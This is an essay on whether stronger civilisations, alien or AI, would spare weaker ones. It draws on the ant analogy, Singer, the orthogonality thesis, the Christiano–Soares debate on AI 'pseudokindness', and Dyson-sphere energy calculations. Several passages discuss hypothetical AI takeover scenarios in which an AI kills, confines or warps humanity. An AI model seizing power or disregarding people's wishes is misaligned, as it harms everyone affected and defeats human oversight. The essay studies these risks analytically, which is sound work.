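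Many people feel free to destroy an anthill because they doubt that ants feel much, or anything. Humans certainly have rich experience, so a civilisation that cares about experience should treat them better than humans treat ants. This difference probably favours humanity, but by less than most people would expect, because price, habit and rarity seem to affect how humans treat animals much more than richness of experience does. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024) describes "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in mammals and birds, but only a realistic possibility of it in insects. A pig almost certainly has a richer inner life than a wood ant. Yet pigs are slaughtered at about six months old, while wood ants whose nest is being relocated are carried in a paper bag, given a ring of sugar and moved only in the season the law allows.

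People who rescue ants are probably moved by feelings that evolved for looking after children and getting on with neighbours, and that extend to other creatures. Aliens who evolved in groups might have similar feelings. An AI might or might not, depending on its training, so Paul Christiano's inference from human kindness to some kindness in AI is open to dispute. Human behaviour can't settle the question, because it only shows how beings with human brains act.

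### If ants had made us

With AI, the weaker party builds the stronger one and tries to shape its goals, whereas ants had no part in deciding what humans would want. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer concedes in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that this difference leaves the ant analogy "very much broken" as a description of how the situation arose. He uses the analogy instead to ask whether ants would be better off if they had somehow made humans do what ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts. He answers in seven short memoirs by "ant-aligned" humans.

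In the first scenario, humans devotedly build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, but they never develop science, so when a disease arrives they can only watch the colonies die. In the second, they have more freedom and a goal that goes wrong. Killing an anteater next to a colony gives them satisfaction, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the anteaters beside the nests to kill them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

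The next three memoirs each describe a safeguard that keeps humans from doing something monstrous but also stops them from helping when it matters most. In the first, humans study disease in their spare time but keep to their old tasks, so they identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it. In the second, humans may only give information, so they can point ants to food but have no way to explain infection. In the third, humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they can steer a sick ant away from the nest but can't use an antifungal.

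In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. It decides to send some ants away at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since ants that understood physics would no longer be much like ants.

In the ant argument, humanity has an advantage if it makes the stronger party, because a maker can at least try to give that party some concern for the weak. Ants could not do this with humans, and nobody could do it with an alien civilisation. Conitzer deliberately leaves out how often the attempt would succeed, but he adds that even success might disappoint. A strong party that does what the weak ask, within limits the weak can understand, may still let them die of something they can't understand.

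In his sixth memoir, humans expand into space to protect one kind of insect on one planet. They hold the ants' way of life sacred, so nobody may alter an anthill or move the ants into space, but humans may do anything else for the ants' safety. They fill Mars with laboratories, use many other planets and resolve never to stop, "throughout the galaxy and beyond". Conitzer worries mainly about what this means for the humans and the ants, but it could be even worse for everybody else. A weak species in the path of these humans would meet a civilisation that expands without limit and has no particular reason to care about it, as the anteaters already have. A civilisation can care greatly about one weaker being and not at all about another, as the case of the pharaoh ants of Berlin might also suggest.

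Conitzer also questions whether the gap between AI and humans would be as large as the gap between humans and ants. Perhaps even a superintelligent AI would understand each subject only about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime's study. People could then still follow what was going on, with effort and help, and have a useful say. He finds it hard to be confident of this, because people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of studying it. If the gap were that small, a conquered human society would be a better comparison than an anthill, though the weaker side could still be treated badly, as the Cherokee were.

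### How far one species can take us

Suppose someone insists on a number. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to get one from very little data. If nothing is known in advance about how often something happens, and it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If we treat humanity as a single trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 2/3 chance that the next civilisation destroys the weak if we count humans as a species that does so, and a 1/3 chance if we count them as one that spares the weak. The answer therefore depends entirely on how we classify a species that runs both slaughterhouses and courses in moving ant nests. The rule also assumes that humans and the next civilisation are drawn from the same population, which is doubtful for aliens and more doubtful for AI. Adding more countries or centuries does not help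 much, because Germans and Fijians, for example, have the same evolved psychology and live in the same economy, so they are not independent trials of what powerful beings are like.

A single case can still refute a universal claim. Humans' treatment of Fiji's ants and the world's chickens shows that a species capable of compassion can do enormous harm to weaker beings, whether as a side effect or for a small gain. But some humans give ants' interests a little weight, and Germany protects wood ants by law, so even a very large difference in power doesn't always lead the strong to disregard the weak entirely. The anthill example therefore can't support the fourth step of the ant argument. Anyone who expects a stronger civilisation to give humans' interests no weight needs a reason based on how that civilisation got its goals.

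The record supports fairly well the forecast that weaker beings will lose nearly everything, even if they can speak, when they live on something stronger beings want a great deal of and few of the stronger beings care about them. Modest concern has often been enough to spare them when this required only a few months' delay or a short move, though usually only for kinds of creature already listed for protection.

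## Would advanced civilisations come to care about weaker ones?

Humans give a little weight to the interests of some weaker beings, but humans are one species with one history. Some optimists think the history hardly matters because concern for others develops from reasoning itself. They expect that any civilisation intelligent enough to cross interstellar space would already have developed that concern, whatever its starting point. If they are right, the fourth step of the ant argument is false for the civilisations it describes.

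### Singer's escalator

The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He begins with social animals that have to justify their conduct to their group. "It was good for me" persuades nobody else, so they have to offer reasons that would hold for any member, which means treating their own interests as no more important than their neighbours'. Eventually somebody asks why the group's interests should matter more than another group's. If the only answer is "because it is our group", that is the kind of answer people have already rejected within the group. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that people may step onto meaning to go only a short way, but find hard to get off before the end. At the end, they give equal weight to the similar interests of every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

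Singer finds the pattern in history. Plato wanted Greeks to stop enslaving other Greeks in war, but he did not extend this to non-Greeks. In many parts of Europe, foreigners once could not inherit property. France abolished that rule in 1790, brought it back under Napoleon for foreigners whose own countries did not give French citizens the same right, and dropped it again in 1819. He sees this as reasoning overcoming first group loyalty and then the demand for reciprocity.

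Singer's argument requires only social instincts and the ability to reason, not moral facts. He doubted that ethical truths were built into the universe, because nobody had explained how we could know them or why they would give us reasons to act regardless of what we wanted. Aliens that evolved in groups might well have both social instincts and reason, but a single AI with nobody to answer to might never start the reasoning that leads to wider concern for others.

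The inconsistency Singer describes also arises only for someone who claims that what they are doing is right. A civilisation that says it is taking a planet because it wants the planet has not contradicted itself, and being more intelligent would not change that. Even people who accept Singer's argument often fail to act on it, as the growth of factory farming since 1981 suggests.

### Finding a moral truth and being moved by it

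Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes. If they are right, it would be odd for a civilisation that had mastered physics to go on getting ethics wrong for a million years. People also tend to avoid what they see is wrong, so advanced civilisations might discover that they ought to treat the weak well, and then do so. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about humanity's long-term future, reports that a surprising number of draft readers expected even a world dictator to work out what was truly valuable and pursue it, given the right conditions.

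Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate people. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must be at least somewhat reluctant to do it, while externalists hold that a person can believe it and not care. Forethought argues that neither view guarantees good behaviour. If externalism is true, a civilisation could know exactly what it owed to weaker beings and ignore it. If internalism is true, learning the moral truth would change what a civilisation wants, so one that likes its present life has a reason not to learn it, just as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity, perhaps because they suspect they would be persuaded to give.

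Internalism still seems rather favourable to weaker beings. An agent that guards its goals, as Omohundro and Bostrom expect, might see moral philosophy as a threat to them, but it would have to know roughly which ideas to avoid before it had thought them through. A civilisation with billions of curious members would also find it hard to keep them all away from moral philosophy for a million years. Externalism is the main obstacle to expecting advanced civilisations to come to care about weaker ones, because on that view they could reflect on morality for ever without changing how they act.

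If there are no moral facts, agreement looks less likely. Forethought compares moral views to two people walking from the same spot in any direction. After ten metres they must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. People's moral views may be similar today because hardly anyone has moved far from the starting point. But Forethought is asking whether people would agree on nearly the best use of the universe, which is a very narrow target. Two civilisations could disagree completely about what to do with a billion empty galaxies and both refuse to kill the inhabitants of one planet. Forethought's pessimism about moral convergence therefore only partly applies to the ant argument.

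### What intelligence leaves open

One argument for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligent agents can want anything, is that knowing what others want does not make an agent want it for them. An angler catches trout by knowing what they like to eat, and a swindler may understand a widow's hopes better than her children do. A more intelligent civilisation would understand humans better, but if it were indifferent to them, learning that they suffer would not by itself make it care.

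Bostrom makes this easier to accept by defining intelligence as something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A critic might reply that rationality involves more than these skills. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, yet his preference seems irrational, and perhaps indifference to other people's agony is irrational in the same way. Bostrom answers that such a man could still be superb at planning. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict what a civilisation would do, since it could plan well enough to dismantle a solar system even if its preferences were irrational.

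Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, built the most careful case on the other side, using premises that he thought Bostrom accepted. It goes roughly like this:

1. A goal such as "make as many paperclips as possible" is too vague to program in full. Do staples count? Does a clip too small to hold paper?
2. The AI must therefore learn what its final goal is. It can't do so by checking against some deeper goal, because the deeper goal would then be the final one, so it looks for the most coherent fit among its beliefs and possible goals.
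3. Coherence requires it to cooperate with its future selves. But software can copy itself and merge, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.
4. Looking backwards, the AI sees that it is itself the descendant of its designers' goals, and that there is no sharp line between their goals and other people's.
5. It ends up looking for a coherent policy that takes in everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

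The fourth step is the weakest. An AI might study its designers' wishes to find out what they meant by "paperclip" without giving those wishes any weight of their own, just as a lawyer can interpret a will without sharing the dead person's affections. Two things can also be very different even when the line between them is blurred, as day and night are. And the argument relies on the AI's descent from its human designers. Aliens have no human ancestors, so it gives them much less reason to care about us than it gives a machine that we built.

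Petersen reports the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible, and he concedes that an AI with a simple goal might not need to learn that goal at all. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. The other 70 per cent includes the possibility that an agent comes to care about others for some reason unrelated to its intelligence.

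The orthogonality thesis is similarly limited, since it is only the claim that great intelligence and complete indifference can go together, not a claim about how often they do. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that most possible minds do not value a universe shared with minds unlike their own. Even if that is true, Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions applies equally to counting possible minds.

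### Why humans started to care

Human concern for others has causes that other agents may lack. In an interview quoted by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Yudkowsky called human niceness contingent and specific to humans, "or at least to evolved creatures". If it is common to evolved creatures, aliens may well share it, so the doubt applies mainly to AI and to aliens who have since redesigned themselves.

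The later growth of human concern may have depended just as much on local circumstances. Forethought suggests that modern liberal values might have been much weaker if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. These values may also suit industrial economies that depend on educated workers, in which case they could fade once machines do the work. Sometimes values change because a stronger party demands it. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy and the Church gave it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

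Many of the groups that won better treatment did so partly through strikes, protests and persuasion. Forethought observes that chickens cannot organise. Humans could communicate with an advanced civilisation, but a strike works only if somebody needs the strikers' labour. In the ant argument, the strong do not need the weak in this way, so one of the main forces that led humans to care about more groups would be missing.

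Wealth might instead lead advanced civilisations to help weaker ones. People get less and less out of each extra unit they spend on themselves, while someone who wants to help others can keep finding others to help. A civilisation a billion times richer than ours might therefore spend most of its wealth on helping others, even if its wish to do so began very weak. Forethought thinks this argument has some force but notes that the behaviour of the rich gives it little support. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5 per cent return yields $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that. Some selfish wants also have no limit, such as wanting more galaxies than one's rival. Still, 6 per cent is well above the zero that the fourth step requires.

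### The dangers of a universal ethic

Weaker beings might not be safe even if advanced civilisations come to care impartially about everyone, as the optimists expect. In their 2011 survey, Baum and colleagues sorted the possible results of contact with aliens into those that would benefit humanity, those that would leave it about as well off, and those that would harm it, on purpose or by accident.

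Whether an advanced civilisation would care about weaker ones depends largely on what it values for its own sake. Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish civilisations, which value only their own lives, happiness or knowledge, from universalist ones, which give no preference to their own. They give some reasons to expect cooperation, including Sagan and Newman's idea that aggressive societies destroy themselves. They also point out that human groups which live sustainably tend to protect the ecosystems around them, either for their own benefit or for the ecosystem's sake, though only the second motive would extend to someone else's planet.

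A universalist civilisation might even destroy humanity to protect others. If it valued civilisations as such, it would want ours to survive, other things being equal. But it might conclude from how humans have spread over the Earth and wiped out other species that they would do the same to their neighbours in space. It would then have a reason to attack before humanity had spread too far to stop. Baum and colleagues add that carbon dioxide from human industry is changing the light that Earth's atmosphere sends into space, so aliens could notice humanity's expansion from far away.

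Universalists could have a reason to destroy humanity even if they thought it was unlikely to threaten others. If humanity has a chance *p* of destroying *n* other civilisations, and each civilisation counts equally, destroying humanity saves more civilisations than it destroys, on average, when *pn* is greater than 1. A 1 per cent chance of destroying a thousand civilisations gives a *pn* of 10. But a civilisation that could destroy humanity could probably also station a few machines in the Solar System and turn back any ship that left. This would protect the others and spare humanity, so universalists of this kind have a reason to kill only if they doubt that containment would work. They are therefore more dangerous when they are only somewhat stronger than we are, or far away.

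The universalist's other motive, replacing the weak with more or happier lives, is harder to rule out. In the inequality *wV* + *B* > *C*, a universalist sets *w* at 1, the same weight it gives its own members. But *C* then includes all the happiness that other beings could have had from the same matter and energy, so *C* could exceed *wV* + *B* even if the stronger party counted every present inhabitant fairly. Singer (2015) accepts something close to this. In a passage about AI in *Doing the Most Good*, he wrote that replacing humans with other conscious, intelligent beings would not in itself be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. He thought that what matters is whether the machines promote the wellbeing of all sentient beings.

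### Spare matter and existing neighbours

Carlsmith thinks that discussions of this kind conflate two questions: what an agent would like to do with spare matter and energy, and how it treats agents who are already there. Writers on AI risk often imagine a machine, nicknamed Clippy, that wants to turn everything into paperclips. Replacing that goal with a noble one would not protect existing people. Carlsmith observes that a perfectly consistent utilitarian with enough power would also kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce happiness.

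Weaker beings are protected by what Carlsmith calls niceness, which means giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. He takes an example from a conversation in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer built by very slow aliens, whose society did things he would hate. Yudkowsky granted that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter them all on his way out, even though he could and they wanted a different world from the one he wanted.

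Carlsmith also imagines a group of friendly, law-abiding humans who are unusual only in that they love paperclips. They work hard, grow rich by honest trade and come to control most of the future. They leave everyone else a large and secure place to live, and turn nearly all the galaxies into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different sort of wrong from killing people and taking their things.

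The two questions give four kinds of expanding civilisation:

| | Gives existing agents' wishes weight | Gives them none |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants paperclips** | Spares inhabited worlds and turns the rest into paperclips | Turns everything into paperclips |
| **Wants as much happiness as possible** | Spares inhabited worlds and fills the rest with happy minds | Replaces the inhabitants with happier minds |

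The fourth step of the ant argument is about the columns, while much of the debate over moral convergence is about the rows. An agent could change rows after a million years of reflection without making its neighbours any safer. Carlsmith describes niceness as part of human ethics and doesn't claim that many kinds of agent would converge on it. Its limits are also unsettled, since people disagree about when something becomes "someone's" and whether wild animals have a right to their territory. Those limits could matter enormously. A civilisation that respected humanity's claim to the Earth, but recognised no claim to sunlight, could build its Dyson sphere and let everyone freeze. Respect for property might not prevent that, but giving weight to what the inhabitants want would.

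### Two outcomes, or something in between

*Colonialism in space*, a 2025 forum post, conjectures that any group of minds ends up either respecting weaker beings or disrespecting them. Crossing the galaxy takes far less time than evolving intelligence, so explorers will mostly find living planets with no intelligent life, and what happens there depends entirely on the explorers. The post imagines good explorers, who keep only small outposts in systems that primitive aliens might one day reach, and evil ones, who take most of the resources. It suggests that the balance between the two is unstable and that there seems to be no third option.

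One commenter described a third option. Conservationist aliens could strip every system with no life, or none more complex than Earth's before the Cambrian period, and protect the systems where complex life has evolved. They would gain nearly everything the evil explorers do and keep far more nature reserves to study. Another commenter thought evil explorers would win in the long run because they would have more resources, though the good ones might respond by dismantling every uninhabited planet to build defences.

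The advantage of being evil depends on how much the good explorers give up. If one system in a thousand has complex life, explorers who spare only those systems give up 0.1 per cent of what they could have taken, and they can use the rest to guard what they spare. The post's good explorers give up much more, because they also leave the weak room to grow. If they reserved every star within 50 light years of a living world, each reserve would hold about 1,600 stars, assuming the density of stars near the Sun. With one living system in a thousand, scattered at random, the reserves would cover about four-fifths of the galaxy. With one in a million, they would cover less than 0.2 per cent. If life is common, competition could therefore make explorers less willing to leave the weak room to grow, but it would hardly affect their willingness to let them live.

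So the mixed policy looks stable enough, and the conjecture lacks a mechanism that would push every civilisation to one extreme or the other. Singer's escalator might slowly move the threshold in favour of simpler creatures, and greed might move it the other way, but neither has to move it all the way. The author also agreed with a commenter that aliens could be both good and "grabby", expanding as fast as they can without destroying young civilisations. We can't predict much from the claim that every civilisation either has or lacks respect for the weak if such respect covers everything from keeping a tiny outpost to taking all but one planet.

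The threshold could have determined whether humans evolved. Complex animals have existed for only about the last 15 per cent of the history of life on Earth, so conservationists who arrived at a random moment in that time would probably have found microbes and taken the planet. They would have wronged no existing being with interests, but humans would never have evolved.

### The zoo

If advanced civilisations do respect the weak, they may already be around us and keeping their distance. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent life might be almost everywhere and might have set Earth aside as part of a wilderness area or a zoo. In a passage quoted by J. N. Nielsen, Ball predicted that, if so, we shall never find them. In a later paper, *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, he estimated that humans could take over the galaxy with unmanned probes in a few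 hundred thousand years, unless somebody else already had.

The zoo hypothesis would weaken the case for treating an empty sky as evidence of destroyers, because young civilisations would also see an empty sky if advanced ones were hiding from them. The physicist Gato-Rivera (2005) suggested in *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that humanity may unknowingly live inside a galactic civilisation that treats it as a protected species, and thought the absence of alien attacks could be a clue to this. But we would also see an empty sky and no attacks if there were no aliens. Gato-Rivera did not think that advanced civilisations necessarily had ethical codes about primitive life, and expected some to be aggressive.

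Being left alone would not prove that anyone cared, either. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) lists several versions of Ball's idea, including a strict no-go zone, discreet study by a few scientists, and the use of Earth as a laboratory. In all of them, the observers want knowledge. In the inequality, that belongs under *B*, the use that the strong get out of the weak, and it would protect humans only while they stayed interesting. Kinder motives are possible. Baum and colleagues note that contact with a far more powerful culture has usually ended the weaker one, so aliens who wished us well might stay hidden or reveal themselves very gradually.

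Critics of the zoo hypothesis usually attack the agreement it requires. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) calls it a "soft" solution to the Fermi paradox, because one civilisation breaking the treaty would end the silence. One early civilisation might set the rules for all the others, since in one simple model the first has the galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years. But it would have to survive for an extremely long time or pass the policy on without a break. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) reports simulations in which civilisations appearing across the galaxy formed several separate groups for most settings. A single club formed only when there were many civilisations, they lasted several million years on average, and each arrived within a few million years of the one before.

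This is a serious problem for the treaty as an explanation of the silence, but it matters much less to whether weaker beings would be protected. A civilisation that broke the treaty by merely contacting us would do us no harm, and rival groups could each protect the inhabited planets in their own territory without any agreement between them.

Hiding from humanity would also be much harder than sparing it. An advanced civilisation could spare humanity by leaving one star alone, but to go unnoticed it would have to leave billions of stars looking untouched or surround the Solar System with a false sky, an idea that Baum and colleagues mention. Many civilisations might spare humanity without ever considering hiding, so if the zoo hypothesis is false, we can infer very little about whether they are merciful.

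## Would a very slight concern for the weak be enough to save them?

Sparing the weak may take much less than a universal ethic. In the inequality *wV* + *B* > *C*, the strong only have to give the survival of the weak enough weight for the left side to exceed *C*, which looks tiny for a civilisation with billions of stars. In 2023 Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued about whether an AI that had taken over the world would care even that much. Christiano called this concern "kindness", but Soares thought the word had too many other associations and proposed "pseudokindness". A "micro-pseudokind" agent uses a millionth of its resources for what existing weak agents want, and a "pico-pseudokind" one uses a trillionth.

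### The case for a trillionth

Christiano starts with human behaviour, arguing that people care a little about what powerless creatures want. They would like actual cows to get some of what cows want, and don't just enjoy the look of cows, which better cow-shaped objects could satisfy. Although they kill cows for food, they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Christiano reckons that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks they would spend much more than a millionth, or $100 million a year, on the wishes of weak agents. That is hard to dispute, given what governments and charities already spend on animals.

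His next step is about how minds are put together. An agent with one simple goal is either kind or not, but an agent with many loosely related wants has many chances to be slightly kind. If each of *n* independent wants has a probability *p* of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a hundred wants and a *p* of 1 per cent, that comes to 63 per cent. Yudkowsky reasons the same way when he expects one of an AI's hundred wants to require a Dyson sphere, so he can't easily object to the form of the argument, though he can dispute the value of *p*. If *p* is one in a million, the chance falls to one in ten thousand. And if the wants all come from the same source, having a hundred of them hardly raises the chance.

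Christiano argues that competition would not remove such a small concern. If a line of AIs uses a trillionth of its resources to help the weak, and grows more slowly by that proportion each time it doubles, it will be about a billionth behind its rivals after a thousand doublings. Whether a mind has a trace of concern must therefore depend on accidents of how it formed, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

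As Christiano read them, Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way. He found this strange because humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, spend over a million times that share. He could accept a 50 per cent chance, or somewhat lower, that an AI would care a little, but thought a chance near zero "seems like a joke".

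One might suspect Christiano of asking whether AI would be kind only because humans happen to be kind and are proud of it, as they are of their art. Another species might ask whether AI would share some quirk of its own. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it. Humans would therefore ask the question even if they weren't kind, so their kindness is a fair sample, though a sample of one.

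Yudkowsky replies that human kindness had peculiar causes. Early humans had to trade favours, were not clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship, and used empathy to predict one another. Later they happened to acquire religions and a belief in moral truth. Christiano thinks such a long list of causes supports his side. If ten independent causes each add a little kindness, species should vary less in how kind they are than if kindness came from a single lucky accident. (With ten equal causes, the spread relative to the average is about a third as large.) Aliens would have their own causes of kindness, and AIs might too, since they learn by imitating people and their trainers reward them for behaving kindly.

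Christiano did find one argument for a difference between humans and AI compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very bright, and had little time to remove their kindness once they could work out how it disadvantaged them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Christiano thinks this matters only if kindness is a handicap in training, but he agrees that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability would eventually lose it.

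This is a good argument against near-certainty that an AI would not care at all, but a much weaker one for any particular probability, because nobody knows *p* or how independent an AI's wants would be. Christiano did not offer it as reassurance. His estimate of a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions already allows for slight concern, and is still that high because he sees most of the danger in conflict and in AIs whose preferences are at odds with human survival.

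### Caring in the wrong way

Soares granted that an AI which spent a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences "in precisely the right way" would have a decent chance of giving them an enjoyable future, but he doubted that it would find the right way. It might grant every wish within a budget, so that only the most careful people ended up alive and well. He also asked whether it would satisfy a baby's present wishes or make the baby grow up.

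In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky add more examples, which they say are not predictions. The AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for ever. It might treat all life forms as people, with nearly equal weight, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might turn everyone into digital minds and leave them alone in a simulated world, where the first to master it would become permanent dictators.

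Soares also denied that humans are pseudokind. He guessed that if humans met a young alien species, they would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of fulfilling its desires. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings who understood friendship. Even if a project takes very few resources, someone may reject it because they see a better use for those resources. An AI that likes having humans around might prefer an altered version of them, just as people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

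Christiano answered that when ordinary people find that their help is unwelcome, they try something else. They ask what the other person wants, and respecting someone's wishes usually includes letting them run their own life. He thought some utilitarians might "help" a species in a way it found as bad as murder, but that this was unusual. Another participant pointed out that anyone afraid of ruining an alien species by helping it can leave it alone.

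Christiano has the stronger argument on the narrow question of survival. Someone who wants to help a weaker species doesn't need a full theory of its good to notice that it objects to being killed, and in several of the futures in the supplement people survive but are badly governed. During the exchange, Soares became a little more inclined to think that an AI would keep existing people and warp them in a direction it preferred, and he wasn't sure he would put his confidence in a bad outcome above 90 per cent. But for people who would regard being warped as a kind of death, being kept alive in this way isn't much better than being killed.

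Oliver Habryka worried that an AI's concern for the weak might not survive its own reflection. Someone in an earlier age might have expected future people to set something aside for the gods, but modern people feel no guilt about neglecting them because they no longer think in those terms. Habryka suspects that "the preferences of existing weak agents" will seem just as confused to a mind that has thought for long enough, and that he himself might end up giving no special weight to whoever happened to be alive in 2022. Christiano doubted that most people would reason their way to sparing nobody. Another participant argued that an AI with any trace of kindness would foresee such an outcome, be horrified and avoid developing that way. This would protect people only if the AI could see where its thinking was leading, and Habryka worries that it would get there through steps that each seemed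 reasonable.

If an AI with many wants can have a trace of kindness by chance, it can also have a trace of spite. One reader told Christiano that he might prefer death to whatever an AI with such a mix of wants would do with humanity. Christiano thought that training gives an AI much less reason to become spiteful than evolution gave humans. That makes spite less likely than kindness, but he offered no figure for either.

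### Seventy-seven dollars

In his essay about sunlight, Yudkowsky responds to people who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, so it receives that share of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking for this light to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18, and writes that "in real life" Arnault says no.

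The comparison is not about whether Arnault is generous. He could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky says that those words do almost all the work, while the $170 billion does very little. Even if Arnault threw $77 at one random thing after another, he would run out of money before he reached the three-billionth, and there are far more possible things than that. Someone who doesn't care about Earth will not happen to pay for it just because it is cheap. (Yudkowsky also argues that people would have nothing to buy the light with.)

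He is right about this, but the essay provides little evidence that *w* would be zero, and the billionaire is a poor guide to how a civilisation with slight concern would act. Arnault has to refuse most requests because so many people could make one. Giving $77.18 to everyone on Earth would cost him about $617 billion, more than three times his fortune. But even if every star had a planet like Earth, a builder of Dyson spheres could spare the light for all of them by giving up only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the stars' total light.

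Rich people also pay for things that are useless to them. Jeff Bezos, for example, paid for an expedition to lift Apollo rocket engines from the bottom of the Atlantic. An AI trained on human writing might take a similar interest in humanity, since it would know more about people than about almost anything else. But it might still give people no say in what happened to them.

### What it takes to keep people, or a planet

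People need far less energy than the sunlight that falls on Earth provides. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 8 × 10¹¹ watts. A trillionth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 475 times that amount.

Growing food takes far more energy than the food contains, because plants waste most of the light they get. If crops turned half a per cent of that light into food, feeding everyone would take 1.6 × 10¹⁴ watts. Adding all the energy humanity uses today brings the total to 1.8 × 10¹⁴ watts, which is less than half of a trillionth of the Sun's output. But a trillionth would be about 450 times too little to light the Earth, so it could support people in shelters but not forests, oceans or the animals that live in them.

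A gap that moved with Earth would let through only the sunlight headed for the planet. Collectors orbiting the Sun can't easily keep such a gap open, because they circle at a different speed from Earth. A simpler design leaves a permanent gap along the whole of Earth's orbit. The share of sunlight that escapes is then Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun, about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is nearly 100,000 times the share a moving gap would let through.

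| What the strong leave | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output | Share for an owner of ten billion such stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for eight billion bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| A fixed gap along Earth's orbit | 1.6 × 10²² | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The whole Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

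An agent with only the Sun would have to care enough to give up much more than a trillionth of its power to leave the fixed gap. If it had ten billion such stars, a trillionth of its power would equal 1 per cent of the Sun's output, which is enough for everything in the table except the whole Sun.

These calculations treat the Sun as a point, but it is a disc, so the gap in the collectors would have to be wider. If the collectors were as close to the Sun as Mercury, a permanent gap that left the whole disc visible from Earth would let out about 0.7 per cent of the Sun's light. A second set of collectors farther out could catch nearly all of the light that missed Earth. Even without the second set, the wider gap would take less than a trillionth of the power of a civilisation that owned ten billion stars.

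Waste heat is a more serious omission. A Dyson sphere has to shed the energy it absorbs as heat. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) notes an exception for energy sent out of the system in other forms, such as radio waves. A sphere inside Earth's orbit that shed its heat evenly in all directions would therefore warm Earth about as much as the Sun does now. Earth would be dark and its plants would die, but it would not necessarily freeze. If the builders then cut a hole for sunlight, Earth would receive both the light and the heat, roughly twice the power it gets today. The temperature at which a planet radiates rises with the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so Earth's would rise by about 19 per cent on the absolute scale, or nearly 50°C.

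A sphere outside Earth's orbit has the same problem, because it radiates heat inwards. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) calculates how such structures would affect Earth if they were made of solar panels. According to Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse?*, a complete swarm near Earth's orbit would make the planet 140°C hotter. Peters proposed a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. It would cover 22 per cent of a complete sphere's surface, as pv magazine reported, and convert 4 per cent of the Sun's power into electricity while warming Earth by less than 3°C.

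If sparing Earth meant giving up the other 96 per cent, slight concern would not be nearly enough. But Peters kept the sphere small partly because the Solar System has limited suitable material, and an advanced civilisation could point its radiators away from Earth or shield the planet from infrared. Collectors drift and break, so the civilisation would have to keep a gap in the sphere clear and the shield in place for as long as there was anyone to protect.

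### A month's delay, and an enemy left alive

Keeping people alive would probably set an expanding AI back more through delay than through lost power. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argued in September 2025 that the AI would mainly lose time. It could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, then move people into them, pausing if necessary, before carrying on. He expects this to delay the AI by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. Christiano had also guessed a month.

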